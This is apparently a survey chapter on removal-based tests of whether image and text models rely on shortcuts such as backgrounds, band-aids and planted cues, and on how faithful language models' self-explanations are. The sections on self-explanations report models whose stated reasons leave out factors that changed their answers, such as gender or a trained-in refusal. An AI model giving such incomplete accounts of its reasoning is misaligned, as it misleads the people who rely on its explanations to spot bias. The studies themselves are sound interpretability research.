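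On OpenImages, another large collection, the background may add almost nothing to gender prediction beyond what the box covering the person reveals. The AUC was 0.631 for the background with the box and 0.622 for the box alone. In a separate comparison, the figures were 0.633 and 0.597. On OpenImages, therefore, a network's ability to predict gender after a box has hidden the person is weak evidence that it uses the scene.

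Other tests by Meister and colleagues show more directly that the scenes differ. A simple model given only a list of which of 80 kinds of object appeared in each COCO picture scored 0.754. Skateboards, ties and snowboards were among the strongest signs of "male", and hair dryers, handbags and teddy bears among those of "female". Even a picture's average amounts of red, green and blue gave 0.580. Meister and colleagues suggest this is because many pictures of men show grassy sports fields, while many pictures of women are close-ups of people with lighter skin.

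Hiding people in training pictures may not stop a model from using gender, because the model can still learn gender from these cues in the setting. But Meister and colleagues trained their networks specifically to find any trace of gender, and they point out that a model trained for another task may not pick up the same traces. The captioning results in Hide and Seek come closer to showing that models use such cues, since hiding ties and hair dryers changed which gendered words existing models preferred.

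### Objects removed from their backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) ran an early, detailed set of background tests in *Noise or Signal*. They sorted photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers, into nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and vehicles. They removed each object by covering the box around it with repeated strips of the surrounding background. They avoided generative inpainting because it might, for example, fill a gap in a flower with an insect.

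They also cut out the objects and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either from the same class or from a random one. Both sets of pictures have the same rough edges from editing, so the difference in accuracy measures the effect of a matching background. The table compares two versions of ResNet-50, one trained on the nine classes and the other on all of ImageNet. Random guessing among the nine classes would give 11% accuracy.

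| Test picture | Trained on nine classes | Trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Background only | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6% | 76.3% |

The network trained on nine classes often recognises the class from the background alone. Its accuracy also falls by 14.3 percentage points when the object is present and only the background's class changes, so it must use the background even then, not just as a backup. The network trained on ImageNet loses 6.0 points, and its accuracy on backgrounds alone is not far above guessing. Xiao and colleagues tested whether finer classes or more training pictures explained the difference between the two networks, but neither did.

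Both versions could have used the background more. A network trained only on pictures without the object reached 50% accuracy on similar pictures and 49% on the originals. These figures roughly measure how much useful information the backgrounds contain, and the ImageNet network used much less of it.

The filled boxes revealed little about the objects they covered. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects against black, so it could learn nothing about backgrounds. It classified 23% of the background-only pictures correctly, which they attribute to the visible size of the box. A more precise mask may reveal more. The network trained on nine classes was right 55.8% of the time when they blacked out the object along its outline, compared with 34.0% when they used a black box. Masking along the outline leaves the object's shape visible, but it also leaves more of the background.

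The paper also states that a network needed the background to classify about 35% of pictures correctly. This is probably too high, because it counts every picture that the network got right originally but wrong when the object was on a random background. A background from another class removes a cue and also adds a misleading one. The editing itself lowered accuracy too. That network, trained on a smaller set of pictures, got 86.0% of the originals right, 73.8% with a new background from the same class, and 53.6% with a random one, so more than a third of the total loss occurred while the background still matched.

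More accurate networks were better at recognising classes from the background alone, but they also tended to lose less accuracy when the background was swapped. A network can therefore get better at using a cue while depending on it less. The newest designs in the comparison date from 2019, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

### Adding and removing the band-aid

Hiding the object can show that a network uses something else, but not what. If researchers suspect that a network uses a particular feature, they can remove that feature instead. One such feature in skin photographs is a large, brightly coloured band-aid. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) traces these band-aids to a study of moles in children, in which the researchers placed coloured patches next to healthy moles. *Finding and Removing Clever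 Hans* (2019) reports that they occur only in the largest class of the ISIC 2019 collection. According to *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), half of the non-cancerous pictures in its ISIC dataset have a patch, and ordinary networks do worst on the non-cancerous pictures without one.

This is what one would expect if the networks used the patch as a sign that a lesion was harmless. But the pictures with patches came from a study of children, so they may also differ from the others in moles, skin or camera. Changing only the patch is a better test because it keeps those the same.

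Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, did this inside a network trained on ISIC 2019. Their method works backwards from a prediction and divides the score among the network's channels, each of which responds to a certain visual pattern. One of the channels with the most credit responded to colourful band-aids. To remove the band-aid, they gradually replaced the activations at its location with average activations for plain skin:

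$$Z(\alpha) = Z + \alpha\, M \circ (\bar{Z}_{\text{skin}} - Z)$$

Here $Z$ holds the activations for the picture, $M$ is 1 at the band-aid's location and 0 elsewhere, and $\circ$ multiplies position by position. The replacement goes from none at $\alpha = 0$ to complete at $\alpha = 1$. In 25 pictures with band-aids, the score for "benign mole" fell on average as $\alpha$ rose. When the researchers copied band-aid activations into 160 pictures without one, the benign score rose more than any other class's score. Some predictions changed to a different diagnosis.

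These experiments test a finished network and leave the lesion in the picture, so they are good evidence that the network uses band-aids even when the lesion is visible. However, the main edits were made in a late layer, where each position responds to a large part of the picture, so activations copied from the band-aid's location could also carry information about the harmless mole beside it. Achtibat and colleagues also inserted band-aids in the first layer, where each position depends on only a few pixels, and the benign score rose there too. Inserting another object of the same size would show how much of the effect is specific to band-aids. Rane and colleagues could measure the effect of their planted lens rims more easily, because they could compare each picture with an exact copy without the rim.

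Other researchers have applied similar edits to more kinds of model. The 2025 study inserts the patches into pictures of melanomas and compares four types of network, including a vision transformer. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tests large models that accept both pictures and text. It adds four purple dots to computer-generated pictures of skin, because doctors' pen marks may accompany serious lesions, and measures the change in the log-probability of "malignant" separately for light and dark skin.

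Removal can also show that a network has a shortcut but doesn't depend on it. Achtibat and colleagues found that an ImageNet network used a faint watermark as evidence for the class "safe" (a strongbox). They switched off up to 20 channels that responded to the watermark, one after another, and found that the watermark helped the network recognise the safe but wasn't necessary. At least one of these channels also responded to a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web, so switching it off removes more than watermarks. By contrast, the network's confidence in "swimming trunks" fell quickly when they switched off channels for bare skin.

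### Removing concepts in combination

If either of two cues is enough for a network's prediction, removing them one at a time may not change it. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) therefore search for combinations of concepts. An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all the other listed concepts are erased. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the prediction. Neither set includes a concept that could be left out.

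Abductive and contrastive explanations distinguish model A, which could use either the concept or the shortcut, from model B, which used only the shortcut. For an input with both cues, A has two abductive explanations, the concept alone and the shortcut alone, and one contrastive explanation, which contains both. B has one abductive and one contrastive explanation, and each contains only the shortcut.

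Canizales and colleagues erase concepts from the activations that a network's encoder passes to its final classifier. They obtain the concept vectors from words, using CLIP, a vision-language model like SigLIP, and learn a linear map between CLIP's activations and the network's own. One of their three erasers computes

$$r = z - C G^{+}(C^{\top} z - t)$$

where $z$ holds the original activations, the columns of $C$ are the concept vectors, and $G^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $C^{\top}C$, which corrects for overlap between the vectors. The list $t$ gives the strength each concept should have afterwards, which is zero for an erased concept and unchanged for the others.

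Suppose the vector for "forest" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "antlers" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a picture's activations are (1, 1, 1). Erasing "antlers" while keeping "forest" gives (1, −0.75, 1). The second number becomes negative to cancel the overlap between the two vectors, which may produce activations that no real picture would. The third number stays the same because both vectors are zero in that position.

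For some correctly classified pictures of deer, "forest" alone was an abductive explanation, and for some ships "harbour" was. The eraser removes only the 150 to 300 concepts on the list, and anything they don't cover stays in the activations. This remaining information was enough for the network to predict "deer" when "forest" was kept, but not when "forest" was erased too. The result doesn't mean that the network would call any forest a deer, but it suggests that the setting contributed, provided the vector for "forest" really represents forests.

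It is doubtful that some of the vectors meet this condition. "Fairy" and "coal" were among the most common explanations for one model's classification of satellite pictures as farmland. Canizales and colleagues used a language model to judge which concepts were relevant to each class, and found that many explanations mixed relevant concepts with irrelevant ones, such as water for ships. They take this as a sign that the networks rely partly on context. They also suggest that differences between networks may come from the quality of the linear maps, so an odd concept in an explanation could come from a faulty map rather than a shortcut in the network.

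The search could return hundreds of explanations for a single picture, but ten or fewer were usually enough to cover every picture in a group, such as all correctly classified cats. To keep the search manageable, the method assumes that restoring an erased concept never moves the network away from its original prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct. A cue that works against the original prediction can break this assumption. Suppose a network classifies a lesion as melanoma despite a band-aid beside it. After the researchers erase the band-aid and some of the signs of melanoma, the network may still predict melanoma, but restoring only the band-aid could change the prediction to benign.

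The erasure also starts only after the encoder has processed the picture. If the encoder infers a ship from the water around it, the activations may contain "ship" even when the ship is hidden, just as bottleneck models predicted a bird's tail from its head. Erasing "ship" would then change the prediction, and the explanation would include "ship" even though the evidence came from the water. To detect this, researchers would have to hide the ship in the picture and check whether "ship" weakens in the activations.

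## Removing concepts from text given to language models

A writer can remove a concept from a sentence and still have an ordinary sentence, which is hard to do with a photograph. For example, shortening "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" to "Excellent lobster and decor" removes the service. But an edit can change more than the writer intended. The shorter review contains only praise, so a reader may conclude that the reviewer enjoyed the whole evening more, including the lobster.

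### Restaurant reviews edited by people

In *CEBaB* (2022), Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used edits like this to test explanation methods. They started with 2,299 reviews from the restaurant site OpenTable. Crowdworkers edited the reviews to make one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or unmentioned, while keeping the rest the same. This produced 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each text, and for 99% of the edits the majority label matched the intended change.

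Five people also rated each text overall from one to five stars, and BERT was trained to predict their ratings. The table compares how much the people's ratings and BERT's predictions rose when an aspect changed from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Rise in people's ratings (stars) | Rise in BERT's ratings (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
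| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues describe BERT and people as well aligned, but BERT responded to service about 45% more strongly than people did. A good explanation of BERT should reveal this difference.

To grade an explanation method, they ask it to predict the effect of each edit. BERT gives a probability for each of the five ratings, so the effect is a list of five differences. If $x$ is a review, $x'$ its edited version, $f$ the model and $e(x)$ the effect that the method predicts, the error is

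$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,x')\in D}\text{Dist}\big(f(x')-f(x),\; e(x)\big)$$

where $D$ is the set of edited pairs. They use three distances. One compares only the direction of the two lists, one only their size, and one both.

The methods included TCAV, INLP and the difference between reviews with and without a concept. None clearly beat a very simple baseline. To estimate the effect of making the food bad, the baseline finds a second review with bad food and the same labels for the other three aspects, then subtracts the model's output on the original review from its output on the second review. INLP tied with the baseline on estimating the direction of the effect.

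The comparison put TCAV at a disadvantage to the baseline, as Abraham and colleagues acknowledge. The baseline uses information about whether an edit makes the review negative about the food or removes any mention of it. TCAV lacks this information, so it has to give the same answer for both edits. The task also favors the baseline, because two reviews that agree on all four aspects usually deserve similar ratings. TCAV predicted the effects of particular edits poorly, but this is a stricter test than ranking the concepts.

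### What later benchmarks changed

Later methods did better than the simple baseline on the same reviews. Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, hid one of the four aspects from each method and measured the errors for BERT. The baseline had an error of 1.52, compared with 0.98 for a model trained on pairs of original and edited reviews. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, had a language model write the edits, instructing it to hold certain other concepts fixed. The model's edits predicted the effects of the human edits better than any form of matching, the baseline's approach of finding a similar existing text.

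That ranking reversed in *LIBERTy* (2026), which did not use human edits as the reference. Toker, Calderon and colleagues wrote equations that determine the concepts in each text. In their set of job applications, the equations produce values for concepts such as gender, education and work experience, and GPT-4o writes a personal statement from these values, a template and an invented persona. To change a concept, the researchers keep the template, the persona and the equations' random inputs the same, recalculate every concept that depends on the changed one, and have GPT-4o write a new statement. The other two sets contain posts describing symptoms and interviews with nurses about workplace violence.

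The table gives average results. The order score is the share of comparisons in which a method correctly identifies which of two concept changes has the larger effect on an output, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Method | Error | Order score |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Edits by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
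| Linear erasure with LEACE (symptom posts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Toker and colleagues argue that language models did well on the restaurant reviews because they edit text much as people do, not because their edits reveal true causal effects. This is plausible, but the new benchmark also measures something different. In the job applications, gender affects an applicant's quality only through concepts such as education and work experience. Changing the gender can therefore change the education too, so a model that ignores gender but uses education will show an effect of gender. The restaurant edits hold the other aspects fixed, so they come closer to showing which concepts a model uses. On the new benchmark, the editing model had information about which concepts might change as a result, but not about the equations that produced the texts. Matching had an advantage because it picked from texts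 produced by those same equations.

Toker and colleagues also report that general-purpose language models respond less to race, gender and age than models trained on the task, probably because developers train them to. On the job applications, GPT-4o responded less to all three than the equations imply. In the nurse interviews, however, it responded more to race than the other four models did, with a sensitivity of 0.724 where the equations imply 0.484.

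### Comparing a model's explanation with its behaviour

Language models can also explain their answers in words, and researchers can check these explanations by editing the question. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give an example in which GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age and personal traits but never gender.

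A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The model under test answers each version 50 times. A concept's measured effect is how much the answer probabilities change (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and its credited effect is how often the model's explanations present it as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between measured and credited effects across the concepts in a question. Because most questions have only a few concepts, the researchers pool information across questions to estimate this correlation.

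They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 30 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 30 from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. In one BBQ question, a rich man and a low-income man help at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the model is asked who is generally incompetent. The table gives each concept's measured effect, followed by the share of explanations that cite it as an influence.

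| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 / 100% | 0.03 / 100% | 0.03 / 55% |
| The men's wealth | 0.28 / 2% | 0.64 / 0% | 0.03 / 10% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 / 2% | 0.03 / 0% | 0.03 / 0% |

All three models almost always answered that they couldn't tell, and the two GPT models explained that the question was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, which made it no clearer, both GPT models often chose the man asking for help. Matton and colleagues infer that safety training makes the models decline to answer when a question mentions social identity, and that the models' explanations omit this reason. The researchers also found a bias when they swapped the men's wealth, with GPT-3.5 more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help when he was rich.

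On BBQ the average scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On the medical questions they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. The uncertainty is too large to rank the models, since the interval for GPT-3.5 on BBQ runs from 0.42 to 1.00. The scores are also correlations, so they don't measure the size of the effects. Claude's three effects on the bake-sale question all round to 0.03, so its score of 0.45 there depends on tiny differences between them and on what the other questions contributed.

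### Unmentioned concepts and wrongly credited ones

An explanation can fail by omitting a concept that affected the answer, as with gender in the nursing example, or by crediting one that had no effect. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind of explanation incomplete and the second unsound. A person who relies on an incomplete explanation may miss a bias, while an unsound explanation may persuade them that the model used evidence that did not affect its answer.

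In one of Matton's medical questions, Claude's explanations seem to omit an influential concept and cite a much less influential one. Claude has to choose a long-term treatment for a young woman who has collapsed at cheerleading practice, denies being underweight and refuses food. Removing her mental state on arrival from the question changed Claude's answers most, with an effect of 0.32, but its explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

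The omission is the clearer failure, because removing the mental state changed the answers. The small effect of the vital signs could mean that Claude didn't use them, or that another cue, such as her refusal of food, was enough without them, as with model A. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mishandle correlated concepts and suggest changing several at once.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) trains models to avoid the same two failures. It inserts something into a prompt and rewards the model for mentioning the insertion if and only if the insertion changed the model's decision.

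### Whether explanations help people predict newer models

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Their test asks whether an explanation helps someone else predict what the model will do next. A model first answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Another language model then predicts its answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

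$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

Across 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, the models scored between 11% and 37%, so every model's explanations helped on average. But for between 5% and 15% of explanations, all five predicting models gave the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, four men would die if a car continued straight and four women would die if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve, which would kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Mayne and colleagues recorded only one answer per question in their main test, so a single switch could be chance, but leaving gender out of the explanation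 is the same kind of omission as in the nursing example.

A good score doesn't show that the explanation describes the model's own reasons. Mayne and colleagues also gave the predictors explanations from a different model that had chosen the same answer. These improved predictions about nine-tenths as much as the model's own explanations did. The difference, between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points, is evidence that a model's explanations contain information about itself that other models can't infer. But most of the improvement could come from any sensible argument for the answer.

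When *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own prediction would change, larger models succeeded much more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved with size in the Qwen 3 family but found no clear trend among the commercial models.

### Deleting what the explanation leaves out

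In September 2026, Luo and colleagues proposed changing the answer to fit the explanation. Their method, the removal wrapper, first has the model answer the question and explain its answer. A second language model lists the concepts in the question, finds those that the explanation doesn't cite as influences on the answer, and rewrites the question without them. The first model then answers the rewritten question in a new conversation, and the user receives only this second answer and its explanation. In the nursing example, the model would choose again from a question that omits both applicants' genders.

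They first tried it on factual questions with an added hint, such as the user's preference for one of the options. On questions where the hint had swayed the model, Matton's faithfulness score rose from 0.274 to 0.873 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.335 to 0.924 for Gemma-4-12B. Telling the models to ignore the user's opinion raised the scores only to 0.475 and 0.574. However, the test suits the method well because each input has just two concepts, the question and the hint. Deleting an uncredited hint brings both its effect and its credit close to zero, which almost guarantees a high correlation.

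BBQ is harder because its questions contain more concepts. The "combined" column shows results when the model also splits the question into parts and answers each separately.

| Model | Ordinary answer | Removal wrapper | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.890 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.733 | 0.803 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.622 | 0.819 | 0.801 |

The intervals around these scores overlap. The wrapper reduced the number of influential but unmentioned concepts from 12 to 6 for Qwen3.5-27B, but didn't reduce it for Qwen3.5-9B. The smaller model's explanations cited different concepts each time it answered, so a concept that the wrapper deleted in one run could affect the answer in the next.

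Luo and colleagues state that the wrapper addresses incomplete explanations but not unsound ones. If a model's first explanation includes a concept that had no effect, the concept stays in the question, so the second explanation can include it again. However, the combined version reduced such cases from 25 to 12 for Qwen3.5-27B.

Using the wrapper also means assuming that whatever the model doesn't mention shouldn't matter. This is reasonable for gender in hiring. But in the medical question, Claude never mentioned the patient's mental state, so the wrapper would delete it, even though it might be good evidence. Since the wrapper discards the first answer, it also doesn't explain why the model gave that answer.

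### Shortcuts in text classifiers

Experiments with text classifiers began with planted cues, as they did with images. Many early cues were as simple as a particular word at the start of a text. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted whole concepts instead. Their classifiers had to predict a beer's rating for palate, meaning how it feels in the mouth. In one dataset, they added a passage about either aroma or appearance to each palate review. Reviews with the lowest palate rating always got an appearance passage, and those with the highest always got an aroma passage. In another dataset, every review got an aroma passage whose rating matched the palate rating.

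They then tested BERT on new reviews with these links reversed or broken. Its accuracy fell from 78.8% to 66.4% in the first dataset and from 91.2% to 69.5% in the second. The aroma rating was always wrong in the second dataset's new reviews, so a classifier that used only the aroma would have scored zero. BERT must therefore have relied on the palate in most reviews, even though it had never needed to choose between the two in training. As with Xiao's swapped backgrounds, some of the drop in accuracy may come from adding a misleading cue rather than losing a helpful one. Zhou and colleagues found that larger language models weren't always more robust to these shortcuts.

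*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looks for cues that nobody deliberately added to the data. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns as short pieces of code, such as a rule that checks whether a sentence contains "never". The researchers use the code to find examples with each pattern and test whether the pattern predicts a label. They also check whether the classifier predicts that label too often on examples that have the pattern but a different correct label. GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and another model checks the result. A pattern counts as used if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label significantly and by more than 3 percentage points.

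They applied this to BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, both trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of 625 proposed patterns, ten passed the statistical tests and the selection that followed. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six. Removing shared words lowered the probability of "follows" by 11 to 15 points, and removing negation from the second sentence lowered the probability of "contradicts" by 7.9 points.

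The cue most strongly associated with its label was a word like "always" in the first sentence and one like "never" in the second. The odds of a contradiction were ten times higher with this cue, yet it failed the test on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a model doesn't necessarily use a strongly correlated cue. The coloured bars are better evidence for that than this cue is. Removing the cue lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, nearly as much as removing negation. The cue occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to detect an effect.

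The counts can also overstate how many separate shortcuts a model has. When several cues occur in the same text, the rewriting removes them together, so Ravuru and Srivastava describe the measured drop as an upper limit on each cue's effect. Three of the nine cues that BERT used are different measures of shared words. In a test on toxic comments, both models used all ten cues when the edits removed them together, but one cue had no significant effect on BERT when removed alone.

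For film reviews, the candidate cues included words such as "stupid" and "superb", and the method detected no use by BERT of the 13 cues it could test. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express the sentiment that the task is about. But a review edited to remove "superb" and stay positive must still contain praise in some other form. The result therefore shows that BERT doesn't depend on those particular words, but it may still rely on other expressions of praise.

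### Mistakes in the edits

The people or models that write the edits can make mistakes, and a mistake can look like an effect of the concept. When Ravuru and Srivastava audited 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. If the other six changed it, a classifier that ignores the cue but labels the edited texts correctly could show a drop of up to 6 points in its average probability for the original label. That is twice the minimum for counting a cue as used. The errors can't have added that much for every cue, since three of the cues moved RoBERTa by less than 3 points. But they make a drop of 7 or 8 points less convincing than one of 15.

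In the original BBQ questions, the model writing the edits often mixed up which answer referred to which person, so Luo and colleagues called the people Person 1 and Person 2. They used Qwen3.5-27B both to run the wrapper and to measure its success. If that model fails to detect a concept, the wrapper won't delete it and the faithfulness score won't count it as unmentioned.

Other mistakes occur when an edit changes one concept but not the others that belong with it. When Mayne and colleagues applied Matton's editing method to descriptions of breast cancer patients, it produced medically inconsistent cases. They avoid this in their main test by using real records that differ from the original in at most two features. But when two features differ, we can't tell which one changed the answer.

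Even a perfect edit changes the wording, and language models can be sensitive to wording alone. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests are unsuitable for evaluating models' explanations of themselves, partly because the tests rarely measure this sensitivity separately. One control, similar to the patches of plain skin, would be to reword the question without changing any concept. If rewording changes the answers as much as removing gender does, the test hasn't shown that the model used gender.

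## Shortcuts missing from the concept list, and whether people notice them

Removal tests and most concept-based explanations cover only the concepts that somebody thought to include. If a model relies on something else, the explanation can still look complete.

### A convincing ranking from a model that uses none of the concepts

Suppose a network detects severe arthritis in knee X-rays using only a small mark that mobile scanners leave on the film. It gives a probability of 0.9 when the mark is there and 0.1 when it isn't. Hospitals use mobile scanners for patients who have trouble walking, so the mark often accompanies real signs of arthritis. An auditor who doesn't know about the mark has labels for three of these signs and compares the network's average output on X-rays with and without each sign.

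| Listed concept | X-rays with the mark (concept present / absent) | Average output (present / absent) | Difference | True removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone spurs | 80% / 20% | 0.74 / 0.26 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Narrowed joint space | 70% / 30% | 0.66 / 0.34 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Cysts | 60% / 40% | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.16 | 0 |

A radiologist might find this ranking sensible, although the network uses none of the three signs. If the auditor erased all three from an X-ray and the output stayed at 0.9, that would suggest the list was incomplete.

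A large unexplained remainder, such as the one Rane and colleagues report with ICON, would also be a warning that a concept is missing from the list. If half the X-rays show bone spurs, the spurs have a correlation of 0.6 with the mark and so account for 36% (0.6²) of the variance in the network's output. If the correlation were 0.95, they would account for 90%, and the small remainder would look like noise. The warning is therefore weakest when the shortcut and a listed concept nearly always occur together.

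Repairs such as Enouen and Galhotra's CBDebug have the same limit, because users can delete only the concepts they are shown.

### The same network explained with two sets of pictures

The choice of labelled pictures also affects which concepts an explanation names. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used two labelled collections, ADE20k with 19,733 pictures and Pascal with 10,103, to explain a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Its simplest method was a regression that predicts the network's output from the concepts annotators had marked in each picture. The top concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal.

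If a collection has few labelled ice rinks, the regression has to use other concepts that tend to occur in the pictures the network classifies as hockey arenas. Collections also differ in how often each concept appears. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones, and "dog" was a top concept for cornfields only with Pascal.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found similar differences with two other methods. NetDissect names individual units of a network after the concepts that activate them, and 60 of 123 units got very different names from the two collections. One was "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. For TCAV, they computed two concept activation vectors for each of 32 concepts, one from each collection. The vectors separated pictures with and without each concept well, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of about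 0.08, close to that of random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Some of the difference between vectors may be the usual variation between runs.

They recommend using labelled pictures that resemble the network's training data. However, such pictures can also contain the training data's correlations, which Yang and Kim avoided by pasting dogs equally often into every scene. Ideally, an auditor would have pictures that look like the training data but combine the concepts more evenly.

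### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower" suggests the network recognises these objects first and infers the room from them. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether this is plausible by comparing how well models can learn the concepts and the classes. They used average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures with a label above pictures without it, and adjusted it for how common each label is. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For the bird photographs used in many bottleneck studies, it was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while its five leading concepts scored between 9.6% and 39.9%.

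They conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. But the comparison is somewhat biased against the concepts, because the scene scores come from a network trained on scenes, while the concept scores come from a linear model on top of another network's fixed activations. A network could also combine weak evidence of a toilet, a shower and a bathtub to recognise a bathroom more reliably than it recognises any one of them. The difficulty of learning a concept is therefore a reason to run a removal test, but it doesn't show that the network ignores the concept.

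### How many concepts people can use

A longer list of concepts is less likely to leave out the shortcut, and some methods use as many as 1,197. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online to test how many concepts people can handle. Each person saw ten photographs and either a list of concepts to tick or, for comparison, ten example pictures for each class. They then picked which of four classes they thought the network had predicted. For the groups with lists, the last column shows how often the concepts they ticked pointed to the right class.

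| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognised | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

Going from 8 concepts to 32 nearly tripled the time participants took without improving the predictions. When asked to trade simplicity against accuracy, 82% of participants preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues take 32 as an upper limit, but people already missed more concepts with 16 than with 8, so the results don't show a sharp change at 32. Ramaswamy and colleagues also note that developers debugging a model may tolerate longer lists than these participants, who knew little about machine learning.

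### Whether people find a shortcut they don't suspect

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanations on networks with planted shortcuts. The networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded knee arthritis, or recognised dog breeds. The shortcut was a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background, and it always indicated one class.

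To check that a network had learned the shortcut, the researchers added it to pictures that the network had put in other classes. If more than 85% of these pictures switched to the shortcut's class, they counted the network as relying on the shortcut. If fewer than 10% switched for any of the shortcuts, they counted the network as normal.

They tested three families of explanation:

- heatmaps, using four methods
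- TCAV
- influence functions, which rank the training pictures by their effect on a prediction.

For bone age, the TCAV list consisted of six parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist. When the researchers added the tag or the stripes to the list, TCAV could reveal that a network relied on them, but it had trouble with the blur even when the blur was on the list. When the list contained only the parts of the hand, the scores of normal and faulty networks did not differ significantly. That result gives an auditor no reason for suspicion, although it doesn't prove that the scores were the same.

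Finding concepts automatically didn't help much. ACE, which cuts pictures into segments and groups the similar ones, can find a tag only if the tag gets its own segment. Adebayo and colleagues found that this happened in 25% of the pictures they tried, and that segmentation didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. One group got a warning about possible shortcuts and the other didn't. The table shows the median answers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

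| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty network. People who were warned what might be wrong but saw no explanation still rated it 4. Without a warning, heatmaps and TCAV lowered the median rating of the faulty network from 4 to 3 and left the normal network's at 4, so "ineffective" is a little too strong. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale and probably wouldn't stop anyone from using the network.

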